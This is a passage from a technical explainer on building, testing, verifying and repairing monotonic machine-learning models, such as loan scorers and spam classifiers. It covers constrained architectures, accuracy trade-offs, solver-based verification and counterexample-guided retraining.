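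Developers usually keep the weights non-negative by training an unrestricted number and using its absolute value or its square as the weight. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) favours squaring because the absolute value has a kink at zero, which makes training converge less well. The paper models the probability that a patient has had an event by a given time, which can't fall as time passes. Some malware detectors and language models also contain layers with non-negative weights.

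The method has a serious weakness when $\sigma$ is ReLU, the most common activation in modern networks, which replaces negative values with zero ($\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$). A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases. The weighted sums in the first layer are straight lines or planes, which are convex. Applying ReLU keeps them convex because ReLU is itself convex and never decreases. Each later layer adds convex functions with non-negative weights, which gives another convex function, so the output is also convex.

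A loan score should often level off as income rises, because an extra 40,000 means less to a high earner. Suppose the right scores are 0.20 at an income of 20,000, 0.60 at 60,000 and 0.65 at 100,000. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so a convex network that is right at both ends can give at most (0.20 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.425 in the middle, well below the correct 0.60. Adding neurons doesn't help. When Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted such a network to the curve $x^3$ between −1 and 1, going from 2 neurons to 32 did not significantly improve the fit on the concave half of the curve.

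The restriction also applies to features meant to be unconstrained, because the later layers make the output convex in them too. Runje and Shankaranarayana's design avoids this by first passing those features through an ordinary network, then combining the result with the constrained features.

### Ways around the convexity problem

The oldest solution is an activation that flattens at both ends, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With enough layers and neurons, these networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function over a limited range. However, the gradient is close to zero where the sigmoid is flat, so a network with poorly chosen starting weights learns very slowly. Its output also stays within fixed bounds, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

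Sill's min-max network solves the problem with linear units alone. It sorts them into groups, takes the largest value in each group and then the smallest of the results:

$$f(x) = \min_k \max_j \,(w_{kj}^\top x + b_{kj}), \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0.$$

A maximum lets the curve get steeper, and a minimum lets it level off. With income $x$ in thousands, $\min(0.01x,\; 0.525 + 0.00125x)$ gives exactly the three scores in the example. But only one unit determines the output for any one applicant, so each training example adjusts only that unit. Runje and Shankaranarayana call these networks very difficult to train and say practitioners don't use them.

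One solution mixes three activation functions in each layer. Some neurons use ReLU, which bends upwards, and others use its mirror image $-\text{ReLU}(-z) = \min(0, z)$, which bends downwards. The rest use a bounded function that equals $z$ between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. None of the three ever decreases, so the network stays monotonic. The proof that the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function relies only on the bounded neurons, but in experiments networks trained better when most neurons were unbounded.

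*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that the bounded activation is unnecessary. Alternating between ReLU and its mirror image from layer to layer is enough, because the two together can form a step:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + \min(0,\; x - 60)\big)$$

is 0 for incomes up to 59,000 and 1 from 60,000 upwards, and a larger weight on $x$ makes the step steeper. A monotonic function of one feature is approximately a stack of upward steps. For several features the proof needs four layers. The first separates the data points from each other, the next two mark out the regions where the function reaches each height, and the last adds up the increases between heights. Those increases are never negative, so the last layer doesn't need negative weights. An earlier proof required more layers as the number of features grew.

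The same work shows that ReLU networks with only non-positive weights can also approximate any monotonic function, provided they have at least four layers and an even number of them. Each pair of sign reversals cancels out, so the score still rises with its inputs, and in between the reversals turn ReLU into its mirror image. Training such a network is still delicate, because a poor choice of starting constants can leave every gradient at zero. The final design therefore removes the restriction on signs altogether. It splits the weights $W$ into their positive part $W^+$ and negative part $W^-$ and computes

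$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b.$$

The first term rises with $x$. The second does too, because it multiplies $\sigma(-x)$, which falls as $x$ rises, by a negative weight. Training can therefore move each weight between positive and negative values, and the standard starting weights in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, worked without adjustment.

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* doesn't remove every drawback of monotonic weights. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that a network with non-negative weights can need far more neurons than one with unrestricted weights to approximate the same monotonic function. Monotonic networks make most sense when the constrained features have to be combined with images, text or other inputs that trees handle badly.

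### Look-up tables and integrals

A lattice is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. Suppose a scorer uses income and savings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and call the rescaled values $a$ and $b$. The table stores one score for each corner: $\theta_{00}$ for low income and low savings, $\theta_{10}$ for high income and low savings, and so on. In between, the score is

$$f(a,b) = (1-a)(1-b)\theta_{00} + a(1-b)\theta_{10} + (1-a)b\,\theta_{01} + ab\,\theta_{11}.$$

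Its slope in income is $(1-b)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + b(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$. This is never negative if $\theta_{10} \ge \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \ge \theta_{01}$, so enforcing these two inequalities during training is enough to guarantee monotonicity in income at every point.

Each feature has its own curve, called a calibrator, that rescales it. The curve consists of straight segments, and training also keeps the points where they meet in order. A calibrator that maps 20,000 to 0, 60,000 to 0.89 and 100,000 to 1 makes the score level off, as in the earlier example.

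People can inspect a lattice easily, because each entry is the score for a combination of features that they can name. But a lattice with two values per feature has $2^D$ entries for $D$ features, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than 268 million for the 28 in a common loan dataset. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) raises this problem and also criticises the rigid way lattices interpolate. Deep lattice networks combine many layers of calibrators and smaller lattices, but they still used 31,403 parameters on COMPAS, compared with 2,317 for Runje and Shankaranarayana's network. A single lattice suits a model that has only a few features and that experts want to check entry by entry.

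Antoine Wehenkel and Gilles Louppe took a different route in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019). They let a network with unrestricted weights compute the slope of the score instead of the score itself, force that slope to be positive, and add it up:

$$f(x) = f(0) + \int_0^x g(t)\,dt, \qquad g(t) > 0.$$

For the curve that levels off, $g$ would be 0.01 per thousand of income between 20,000 and 60,000, which adds 0.40 to the score, and 0.00125 per thousand between 60,000 and 100,000, which adds 0.05. The weights of $g$ can have any sign because only the output of $g$ has to be positive.

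A computer can only approximate the integral, so it has to evaluate $g$ many times for each prediction, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is. The construction most naturally handles one constrained feature at a time, so it suits problems with a single special variable, such as time. It also suits models that need to run a function backwards, since a function that always rises has exactly one input for each output.

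### Adding a slope that outweighs any fall

If a function can never fall faster than a known rate, adding a line that rises at that rate makes it monotonic. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, build their model on this idea. They train a network $g$ whose slope in every feature lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and compute

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i,$$

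where $S$ is the set of constrained features. The slope of $f$ in each of those features then lies between 0 and $2\lambda$.

With $\lambda = 0.005$ per thousand of income, $g$ can fit the earlier example by rising 0.20 between 20,000 and 60,000 and then falling 0.15 between 60,000 and 100,000. The added line rises 0.20 over each range, so the score gains 0.40 and then 0.05, as required. With $\lambda = 0.004$, the score could gain at most 0.32 over the first range, so developers have to choose a $\lambda$ large enough for the steepest part of the true relationship.

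To limit the slope of $g$, Nolte and colleagues rescale each layer's weights so that the product of the layers' norms can't exceed $\lambda$. They use a norm that limits the slope in each feature separately. The more familiar limit, on the overall length of the gradient, would work less well. With that length limited to $\lambda$, the model could never be flat in two constrained features at the same point, even if neither mattered there. Being flat in both would require $g$ to have a slope of $-\lambda$ in each, and its gradient would then have length $1.41\lambda$.

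Flat stretches also require $g$ to reach its maximum slope, which is a problem with ReLU. Because ReLU discards part of the signal, a ReLU network with limited weights can't reproduce even the function $|x|$. The model instead uses the GroupSort activation, which divides the values in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting rearranges the values without shrinking them, so $g$ can reach its maximum slope. There is a proof that such networks can approximate any function with the required slope limit for one way of scaling the weights, but not for the paper's main scheme.

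A known slope limit also gives some protection against adversarial examples. If an attacker changes the features by a total of $\Delta$, the score can move by at most $2\lambda\Delta$. This bound grows with $\lambda$, so a model that needs steep slopes gets less protection.

The method came from particle physics. The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produces about 40 terabits of data per second and must decide in real time which collisions to keep. Physicists wanted a classifier that treated more extreme collisions as more interesting, because the training data cannot include undiscovered particles. An ordinary network rejected some particles that had travelled unusually far before decaying. The monotonic network kept them at a nearly constant rate, but missed a few per cent more of the wanted particles overall. Monotonic boosted trees also worked, but their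 jagged boundary between accepted and rejected collisions could cause problems in later analysis. LHCb adopted the monotonic network, accepting lower average performance in return for predictable behaviour on rare inputs.

### SMiLE, one scheme for several properties

Apart from the slope limit's side benefit, the methods so far work only for monotonicity. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) handles any rule requiring that if two inputs differ by amounts within given limits, their outputs also differ by an amount within given limits. For monotonicity, an applicant who has a lower income than another but is otherwise identical may not get a higher score. For robustness, if every feature differs by at most $\delta$, the outputs may differ by at most $\epsilon$. For individual fairness, if only a protected attribute such as race differs, the outputs may differ by at most $\epsilon$.

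Checking such a rule for every pair of inputs to a large network usually takes too long. Francobaldi and colleagues add two much smaller models, which compute a lower and an upper limit for each input. The system clips the large network's internal result to that range, and a final linear layer turns it into the output. To test the rule, a solver looks for two inputs, and a value within each input's range, that would together break it. If it finds no such pair, the rule holds for the complete system. The solver doesn't need to analyse the large network, because the clipped values can't leave their ranges.

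Training has three phases. The first fits all the parts to the data and keeps the lower limit below the upper one. The second repeatedly uses the solver to find a pair that breaks the rule and adds a penalty that grows until the violation disappears. The third stops fitting the data and changes only the small models and the final layer, as little as possible, until the solver proves that no violation remains. The guarantee therefore comes from a proof rather than from the model's structure, as in the solver-based checks of Liu and colleagues and Sivaraman and colleagues, but the solver has a much easier problem.

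The shortcut has a drawback for monotonicity, because the solver may compare an input with itself and let each copy take any value in the range. If the range at some income ran from 0.50 to 0.56, the solver could pick 0.56 for one copy and 0.50 for the other and report a violation. It can therefore certify a monotonic model only when the ranges have shrunk to almost nothing. At that point the small models determine the score, and the large network adds very little. Robustness and fairness rules allow wider ranges, because they tolerate a difference of up to $\epsilon$.

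Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity only on nine artificial curves of the form $x + \alpha\sin(\omega x)$. All nine models passed the final check, and the fit was acceptable even when the true curve fell in many places. They didn't compare these models with any other monotonic method.

In the robustness test, models classified images of handwritten digits as zero or not zero. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.6% to 66.8%. SMiLE scored 95.9% on clean images and 92.2% under attack, while CROWN-IBP, a method designed for robustness, scored 99.6% and 99.3%. SMiLE's scores are less impressive than they look because only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a model that always answered "not zero" would score about 90%, even under attack. SMiLE's main advantage was speed. It classified and certified 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds,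 compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

The fairness tests limited how much a change of race alone could alter a model's predictions of reoffending, law school admission or local crime rates. SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair, a method that penalises such changes during training, and its largest change in output was generally no bigger than CertiFair's. SMiLE also comes with a proof that the limit holds for every possible input, which CertiFair lacks. However, leaving race out of the inputs would satisfy the limit perfectly, and the model could still rely on proxies for race.

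The experiments each enforced a single property, so they don't show whether one model could satisfy several. SMiLE is most useful for rules that no specialised design covers. For monotonicity alone, the simpler constructions give the same guarantee without a solver.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Researchers have compared many of these methods on the same public datasets. The accuracy figures in this table come from *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, and the parameter counts come from Runje and Shankaranarayana and from Nolte and colleagues.

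| Method | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease | Parameters (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | – | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 42,000 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 31,403 |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | – |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 2,317 |
| Slope limit | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 37 |
| Positive and negative parts | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | – |

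These figures don't support a firm ranking of the newer methods. Apart from the last result on heart disease, the bottom four rows differ by a few tenths of a point on the two larger datasets and by one point on the third. How carefully researchers set up a method can change its score by more than that. Runje and Shankaranarayana reported 67.3% on COMPAS for a plain network with non-negative weights, two points lower than the later figure for the same type of network. They also averaged the best five of ten runs for their own method. And if 37 parameters are enough to match the best networks on COMPAS, results on that dataset are little help in judging which method is most flexible.

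None of these comparisons includes the same network without the constraint, so they can't isolate how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy. A few other experiments do make that comparison. *MonoCon* (Gokhale, 2025) put a small monotonic network on top of an image classifier and compared it with an otherwise identical one whose weights could be negative. The other rows restate results from the credit and law school experiments described earlier, with error rates converted to accuracy.

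| Data | Model | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with constraint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 666 credit-card applications | Neural network, soft constraint | 75.4% | 78.2% | Sill and Abu-Mostafa |
| Law students | Additive model | 94.89% | 94.97% | Wang and Gupta |
| Give Me Some Credit | Additive model, soft constraint | 93.4% | 93.5% | Chen and Ye |
| COMPAS | Additive model, soft constraint | 65.9% | 65.7% | Chen and Ye |
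| Taiwan Credit, 24 features | Additive model | 82.02% | 80.86% | Wang and Gupta |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Image classifier | 78.32% | 77.01% | Gokhale |

In the image experiment, unlike the others, nobody had a reason to expect the network's internal features to act in one direction. Gokhale used the constraint to make the network's output more compact. With the constraint, 14 dimensions captured 99% of the output's variation, compared with 78 without it.

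The only substantial gain came on the smallest dataset, which had 666 applications. A flexible network can easily fit chance patterns in so little data, and a correct constraint prevents some of that. But early stopping alone achieved part of the gain. A constraint seems most likely to improve accuracy when data are scarce, the constraint has the right direction and little else limits overfitting.

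Koklev's experiments fit this explanation. He tuned every boosted-tree model by cross-validation, which already guards against overfitting, so the constraints had little left to improve. Across 15 combinations of dataset and library, they produced no statistically detectable gain in AUC. The largest gain, 0.5% with the CatBoost library on the 700 training examples of German Credit, could easily have been due to chance. The Brier score improved detectably in only one case, by 0.2% on Lending Club, also with CatBoost.

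Some measures can hide how much constraints worsen a model's performance. On the Polish bankruptcy data, constraints reduced AUC by only 2% to 3%, but reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 14% to 16%. The second measure depends on how many of the companies that a model flags really go bankrupt. Fewer than 5% of the companies did, so the drop in AUC would greatly understate the loss for a bank trying to find them.

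A model that is guaranteed to be monotonic by construction can also be less accurate than one trained with a well-designed soft constraint. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) adds an auxiliary network during training to steer the main one towards monotonicity. In one experiment, this gave a lower error than the network built from positive and negative parts, and a check on a dense grid of points found no violations in any of ten runs. A simple penalty on violations did not remove them all. But a grid check can't rule out violations between the points, so a developer who needs certainty would still have to verify the model.

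Developers can test whether their constraints suit the data by reversing them. When Koklev did this with XGBoost, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2%, which is strong evidence that the original directions were right. On the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced AUC by only 1.6 times as much as the original ones, which fits Koklev's suggestion that some of the original constraints were wrong.

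## Checking a trained model and repairing it with counterexamples

Building in a constraint suits a developer who is about to train a new model. But a lender may have bought its scoring model from a vendor, or may already use an ordinary network that would be expensive to replace. It then has to check whether that model is monotonic and repair it if it isn't. Testing means running the model on selected pairs of inputs to look for counterexamples, while verification means trying to prove that none exist.

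### Testing by search

A tester only needs to submit inputs and read the scores. The simplest test is to draw a random application, raise the income, and compare the two scores. Any counterexample found this way is real because the model produced both scores, but the model may still have counterexamples even if the test finds none.

Testing random pairs can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the loan scorer's two dips occur only for applicants with one combination of debt and job tenure, and its score for them changes linearly between the four incomes in the earlier table. For these applicants, the scorer ranks about 29% of random pairs of incomes between 40,000 and 70,000 in the wrong order. If one application in 10,000 has that combination, a test of 1,000 random pairs has about a 3% chance of finding a counterexample.

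Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, make the search more systematic by working on a simplified copy of the model:

1. They submit mostly random inputs to the model and train a decision tree to imitate its answers.
2. They translate the tree into logical formulas and give these to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a pair of inputs that the tree puts in the wrong order.
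3. They run that pair through the real model. If the order is wrong there too, they have a counterexample.
4. If not, they ask the solver for variations on the pair. When none of these works either, they retrain the tree on the inputs where it disagreed with the model, and search again.

Monotonic training data don't guarantee a monotonic model. The paper gives an example with five past loans, in which people with higher incomes or longer employment contracts never received smaller loans. Its decision tree fits all five cases but offers a high loan to someone with an income of 30,000 and a contract length of 9, and only a medium loan to someone with the same income and a contract length of 10.

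Sharma and Wehrheim tested 90 models, made by training nine algorithms on ten datasets. Their tree-based search found violations in 68 of them. Adaptive random testing, which spreads its random pairs as widely as possible, found violations in 58, and a standard tool for property-based testing found them in 42. The other two methods also found violations in nine models that the tree-based search missed. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate and the trees probably imitated them poorly.

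Eight of the ten logistic regression models failed. A two-class logistic regression's score can only rise or only fall as a feature increases, so when such a model fails, its score moves steadily in the opposite direction from the one the tester expected, rather than dipping at random. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the expected directions partly from their own assumptions about each subject, so some failures may reflect a wrong assumption rather than a faulty model.

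The search also found violations in two of the ten LightGBM models, even though Sharma and Wehrheim had trained them with monotonic constraints. Neither rival method found these violations, and the paper doesn't explain them. One possible cause is that constraining the score of each class doesn't fix the order of the predicted classes when there are more than two. Developers should therefore test the finished model even if they have switched on a library's constraint setting. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool that applies the same approach to other properties the user specifies, including freedom from discrimination and security requirements.

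### Proving that no counterexample exists

Verification needs access to the model's weights. It works best on ReLU networks, because each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. When the set of units that are on is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear.

Sivaraman and colleagues encode each unit for an SMT solver as two rules. For a unit with input $y$ and output $z$, if $y > 0$ then $z = y$, and if $y \le 0$ then $z = 0$. To check monotonicity, they encode the network twice, once for each input in a pair, and use the solver to search for a counterexample. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

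Liu and colleagues look for a negative slope instead of a pair. A network with one hidden layer has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\text{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + b_i),$$

and its slope in feature $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i a_i w_{i\ell}\, z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The network is monotonic in that feature if the smallest slope anywhere in the input range is at least zero. To find the smallest slope, a solver has to choose an input and a setting for every switch $z_i$ that agrees with that input. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that $w_i^\top x + b_i$ can take, the condition

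$$l_i(1 - z_i) \;\le\; w_i^\top x + b_i \;\le\; u_i z_i$$

forces the switch to 1 when the middle term is positive and to 0 when it is negative. This is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a problem with linear conditions in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle such problems routinely.

For applicants with the faulty combination of debt and tenure, the loan scorer could be this small network, with income $x$ in thousands:

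$$f(x) = 0.60 - 0.005\,\text{ReLU}(x-40) + 0.016\,\text{ReLU}(x-50) - 0.013\,\text{ReLU}(x-60).$$

The model gives 0.60, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.64 at the four incomes. Its slope is $-0.005z_1 + 0.016z_2 - 0.013z_3$. Turning the middle switch off and the other two on would give a slope of −0.018, but the conditions rule this out because any income above 60,000 is also above 50,000. The lowest slope at any possible income is −0.005, between 40,000 and 50,000, so the check fails. If the developer repairs only that dip, the next check will find the slope of −0.002 above 60,000, which random testing could easily have missed.

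A solver doesn't always have to find the exact minimum. It gradually raises a lower bound on that minimum, and the network passes the check once the bound reaches zero. For networks with 100 units in the first layer, Liu and colleagues completed the check in under four seconds on a 48-core machine. They consider exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 switches.

Adding layers makes the problem much larger. The slope of a deep network depends on products of switches along every path from input to output, and the direct method needs a new variable for each product. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues expect solvers to fail at that size even with an hour to run.

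They therefore cut a deep network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network. But the check can also reject a monotonic network, because two falling functions in a row make a rising one. To avoid this, they penalise falling slopes in every block during training and multiply the penalty by ten each time a block fails.

Networks that pass the check are more varied than networks with non-negative weights. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained features to the output had a negative product of weights, so nobody could have confirmed that it was monotonic from the signs of its weights alone. This extra freedom helped little on COMPAS, where the certified network reached 68.8% accuracy and several networks that are monotonic by construction have since done slightly better.

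Developers may be able to check a large image network over only a small part of its input range. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes such checks for an industrial wildfire detector. Each check fixes a background image $b$ and a target $t$, and adds a layer in front of the network that computes $b + s\,t$. The intensity $s$ is then the only input that varies, so a standard verifier can check the network's response over a range of intensities. A pass proves that the network responds correctly over that range only for that background and target.

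### How hard the check is

No known method can quickly check monotonicity for every ReLU network, and probably none exists. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this problem is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer always has a short proof, but a "yes" answer may not. Here the proof of a "no" is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network twice. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and a method that solved one of them quickly in every case would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

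The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a given formula, which is a standard hard problem. Wurm builds a ReLU network $g(z)$ whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, $g$ is zero for every input. If some assignment does, $g$ reaches 1. Wurm then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and defines

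$$M(z, t) = \text{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If $g$ is always zero, $M$ is always zero, so it never falls as $t$ rises. If $g$ reaches 1 for some $z$, then raising $t$ from 0 to 1 at that $z$ lowers $M$ from 1 to 0. Anyone who could quickly check whether $M$ is monotonic in $t$ could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already shown this for ReLU networks and a broader family of monotonicity rules. Wurm's version builds the network from ReLU units, and the argument extends to other activations. The problem is at least as hard for sigmoid networks, and probably harder.

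Certifying that a ReLU network is robust to small changes belongs to the same complexity class. Wurm concludes that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness and that the same solvers apply. This equality holds for the worst case, but in practice the two checks can take very different amounts of time. A robustness check usually covers a small neighbourhood of one input, where most units stay on or stay off, so the solver has few units to decide. A monotonicity check covers the whole input range, where almost any unit may switch. With 100 undecided units, there are up to $2^{100}$ on/off settings, or about $10^{30}$. Solvers can often rule out most of these without trying them, which is how Liu and colleagues finished in seconds, but this is not guaranteed to work on other networks.

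A developer can't count on a complete check for an ordinary network with millions of units. Wurm doesn't discuss large models specifically, and the result doesn't show that any particular large network is impossible to check, since its structure may make the proof easy. In practice, a developer can test the network, verify narrow slices as in the wildfire system, or build in the constraint from the start. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds it in by using networks with non-negative weights, which need no such check, whatever their size.

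### Correcting the score at prediction time

Once a model has failed a check, the developer can leave it as it is and correct its scores as it produces them. Sivaraman and colleagues do this in COMET, their tool for repairing ReLU networks. When an application arrives, COMET searches all versions of it with equal or lower values in the constrained features and returns the highest score among them:

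$$f^u(x) = \max\{\, f(x') : x'_i \le x_i \text{ for } i \in S,\; x'_k = x_k \text{ for } k \notin S \,\}.$$

Sivaraman and colleagues call this the upper envelope. The lower envelope is the lowest score among versions with equal or higher values. For the loan scorer, with incomes limited to the range from 40,000 to 70,000, the two envelopes are:

| Income (all else equal) | Original score | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
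|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 70,000 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Both envelopes remove both dips, including the one the developer hadn't noticed. The upper envelope can't fall as an applicant's income rises, because a higher income only adds versions to the search. Every version available at 50,000 is still available at 60,000, and adding versions can't lower the maximum. The lower envelope can't fall either, because a higher income only removes versions from its search, and removing versions can't lower the minimum.

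The choice of envelope affects who gets a loan. At the cut-off of 0.58, the original scorer rejects only the applicant who earns 50,000. The upper envelope approves all four applicants, while the lower envelope rejects the two with the lowest incomes. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better, but a lender might reasonably treat the choice as a policy decision.

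When several features are constrained, COMET has to search them jointly. Suppose a score should rise with each of two features, and compare an applicant at (3, 5) with one at (7, 5). If the search can change only one feature, the applicant at (3, 5) can receive the score from (3, 3), but the applicant at (7, 5) can't, because reaching (3, 3) from there means lowering both features. The better applicant may then get the lower score. A joint search avoids this because any point it can reach from (3, 5) it can also reach from (7, 5).

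Computing the envelope is much easier than running a full check. The applicant's data are known, so the solver needs only one copy of the network and varies only the constrained features. On Auto MPG, a dataset of cars and their fuel consumption, this added a few seconds to each prediction. Finding the worst violating pair for a single feature took 48 minutes, although the best networks for that dataset had only three layers of 12 hidden neurons. The time per prediction still grows with the size of the network. A few seconds is acceptable for a loan application, but not for a service that must score thousands of items per second.

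The envelopes hardly affected accuracy on four datasets, even where the original networks often broke the monotonicity rule. Between 1.4% and 98.9% of test inputs had a counterexample, depending on the dataset and the constrained features. The 98.9% came from a heart-disease model with two constrained features, whose accuracy stayed at 85% after the correction. This can happen because a corrected score changes a diagnosis only if it crosses the cut-off. On Auto MPG, the original network had a mean squared error of 9.33, and the envelopes had errors between 9.19 and 9.63.

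### Retraining on the worst counterexamples

COMET can also retrain the network so that the envelope has less to correct. After each round of training, it searches for the two worst counterexamples for each training input. These are the input with lower values in the constrained features that scores furthest above the training input, and the input with higher values that scores furthest below it. COMET adds any counterexamples it finds to the data and trains again.

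Starting the search from training inputs is faster than looking for arbitrary pairs. It also keeps the search closer to realistic cases, because a solver that can choose both members of a pair may return two applicants unlike any real applicant.

When the output is a number, the new target is again an average of predictions, this time for the training input and its counterexamples. Suppose the loan scorer gives a past applicant with an income of 45,000 a score of 0.575. The worst counterexample at a lower income is 40,000, with a score of 0.60, and the worst at a higher income is 50,000, with 0.55. All three get the target (0.60 + 0.575 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.575, which flattens the dip. For a past applicant at 60,000, the search finds only one counterexample, at 70,000, and both get the target 0.65. One such applicant in the training data would have been enough for the search to find the second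 dip.

When the output is a class, the copied label can be wrong. If an applicant with an income of 60,000 defaulted, COMET also labels a version of that applicant with an income of 70,000 as a defaulter, although nobody knows whether that person would have repaid. Sivaraman and colleagues present both labelling rules as heuristics and justify them by their results.

Retraining reduced test counterexamples by 62% on average, but the reduction varied widely. For working hours in a census dataset, retraining removed all 84 counterexamples. For the heart-disease model with two constrained features, it only reduced the average from 60 to 40. For the number of rooms in Boston Housing, a dataset of house prices, the average fell from 8 to 6.3.

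Retraining often improved accuracy as well. When Sivaraman and colleagues constrained the effect of the local crime rate on Boston house prices, the mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66. The improvement is uncertain, because the errors had standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.9 across only three splits of the data. On Auto MPG, the error fell from 9.33 to 8.63 with three constrained features. On the two classification datasets, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

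Applying the envelope to the retrained network restored the monotonicity guarantee and lowered the Boston error further, to 11.07. However, when Sivaraman and colleagues selected the retrained version with the fewest counterexamples instead of the one with the lowest training error, its envelope was less accurate than the original network's envelope.

### Turning each counterexample into a lasting constraint

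COMET relies on a guess about what the scores in a counterexample should be. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by requiring only that the scores be in the right order, and it enforces that requirement for the rest of training.

Chen and colleagues' classifier is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. One example detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its two features are whether the site runs WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and how many web workers, or background tasks, the site starts. One rule adds −1.99 if the site has no WebAssembly and at most one worker. The classifier flags a site if its score is zero or higher. Mining software often runs many workers at once, so they require that more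 workers never lower a site's score.

The repair takes four steps:

1. A verifier searches for a violation. It finds that a site with WebAssembly and one worker scores higher than the same site with three workers.
2. The program identifies which rules produced the two scores. Here each score comes from a single rule, and the rules add $R_1$ and $R_2$.
3. The program adds the constraint $R_1 \le R_2$ and retrains the classifier for one pass through the data, adjusting it to fit the data as well as possible within that constraint.
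4. The verifier checks the new classifier. In this example it finds no more violations, so the repair is finished.

The constraint applies to every pair of sites that trigger the same two rules, not just the pair that revealed the problem. The program also keeps all earlier constraints, so fixing a new violation can't bring back an old one, as it could with COMET's retraining.

To train a full-sized classifier, a "booster" adds a decision tree with XGBoost to improve accuracy, and a "fixer" then repeats the four steps until the verifier finds no violations. Then the booster adds another tree. The verifier is again an integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record which conditions and rules hold for each member of the pair. The loop can fail if the constraints contradict each other, but Chen and colleagues obtained working classifiers for all the properties they tried.

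### What verification costs

Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers with several others on 40,000 Twitter accounts, some of which belonged to spammers. They chose the constraints partly by how much it would cost a spammer to get around them. In 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum, they found that prices rose with the number of followers, so they required that more followers never make an account look more suspicious. Accounts with names of up to four characters were priced at an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those with longer names, so they also required that a longer name never make an account look less suspicious.

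| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | No |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.7% | Yes, proved |
| Ordinary neural network | 86.4% | 2.5% | No |
| Network trained adversarially for monotonicity | 83.2% | 2.6% | No, violations found |
| Network with non-negative weights | 78.3% | 2.5% | Yes, by construction |
| Rule ensemble, monotonicity only | 83.2% | 3.2% | Yes, proved |
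| Rule ensemble, five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% | Yes, proved |

The network's adversarial training covered only violations near the training data. The resulting model detected 3.2 percentage points fewer spammers than the ordinary network, and a later search still found violations. The same happened on the study's two other datasets, which covered cryptojacking and spam links. Retraining can make violations rarer, but a developer who needs to rule them out has to verify the model or build in the constraint.

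When monotonicity was the only property needed, building it into the model clearly worked better on this dataset. Monotonic XGBoost caught 3.5 percentage points more spammers than the rule ensemble with the same guarantee, and raised fewer false alarms. The ensembles took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with about a minute for plain XGBoost.

The extra time makes more sense for properties that XGBoost can't enforce. The last ensemble in the table satisfies four besides monotonicity. All of them limit what a spammer can gain from small or cheap changes, such as posting fewer links or rewriting the profile:

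- Under *stability*, changing one cheap feature can't move the score by more than a fixed amount.
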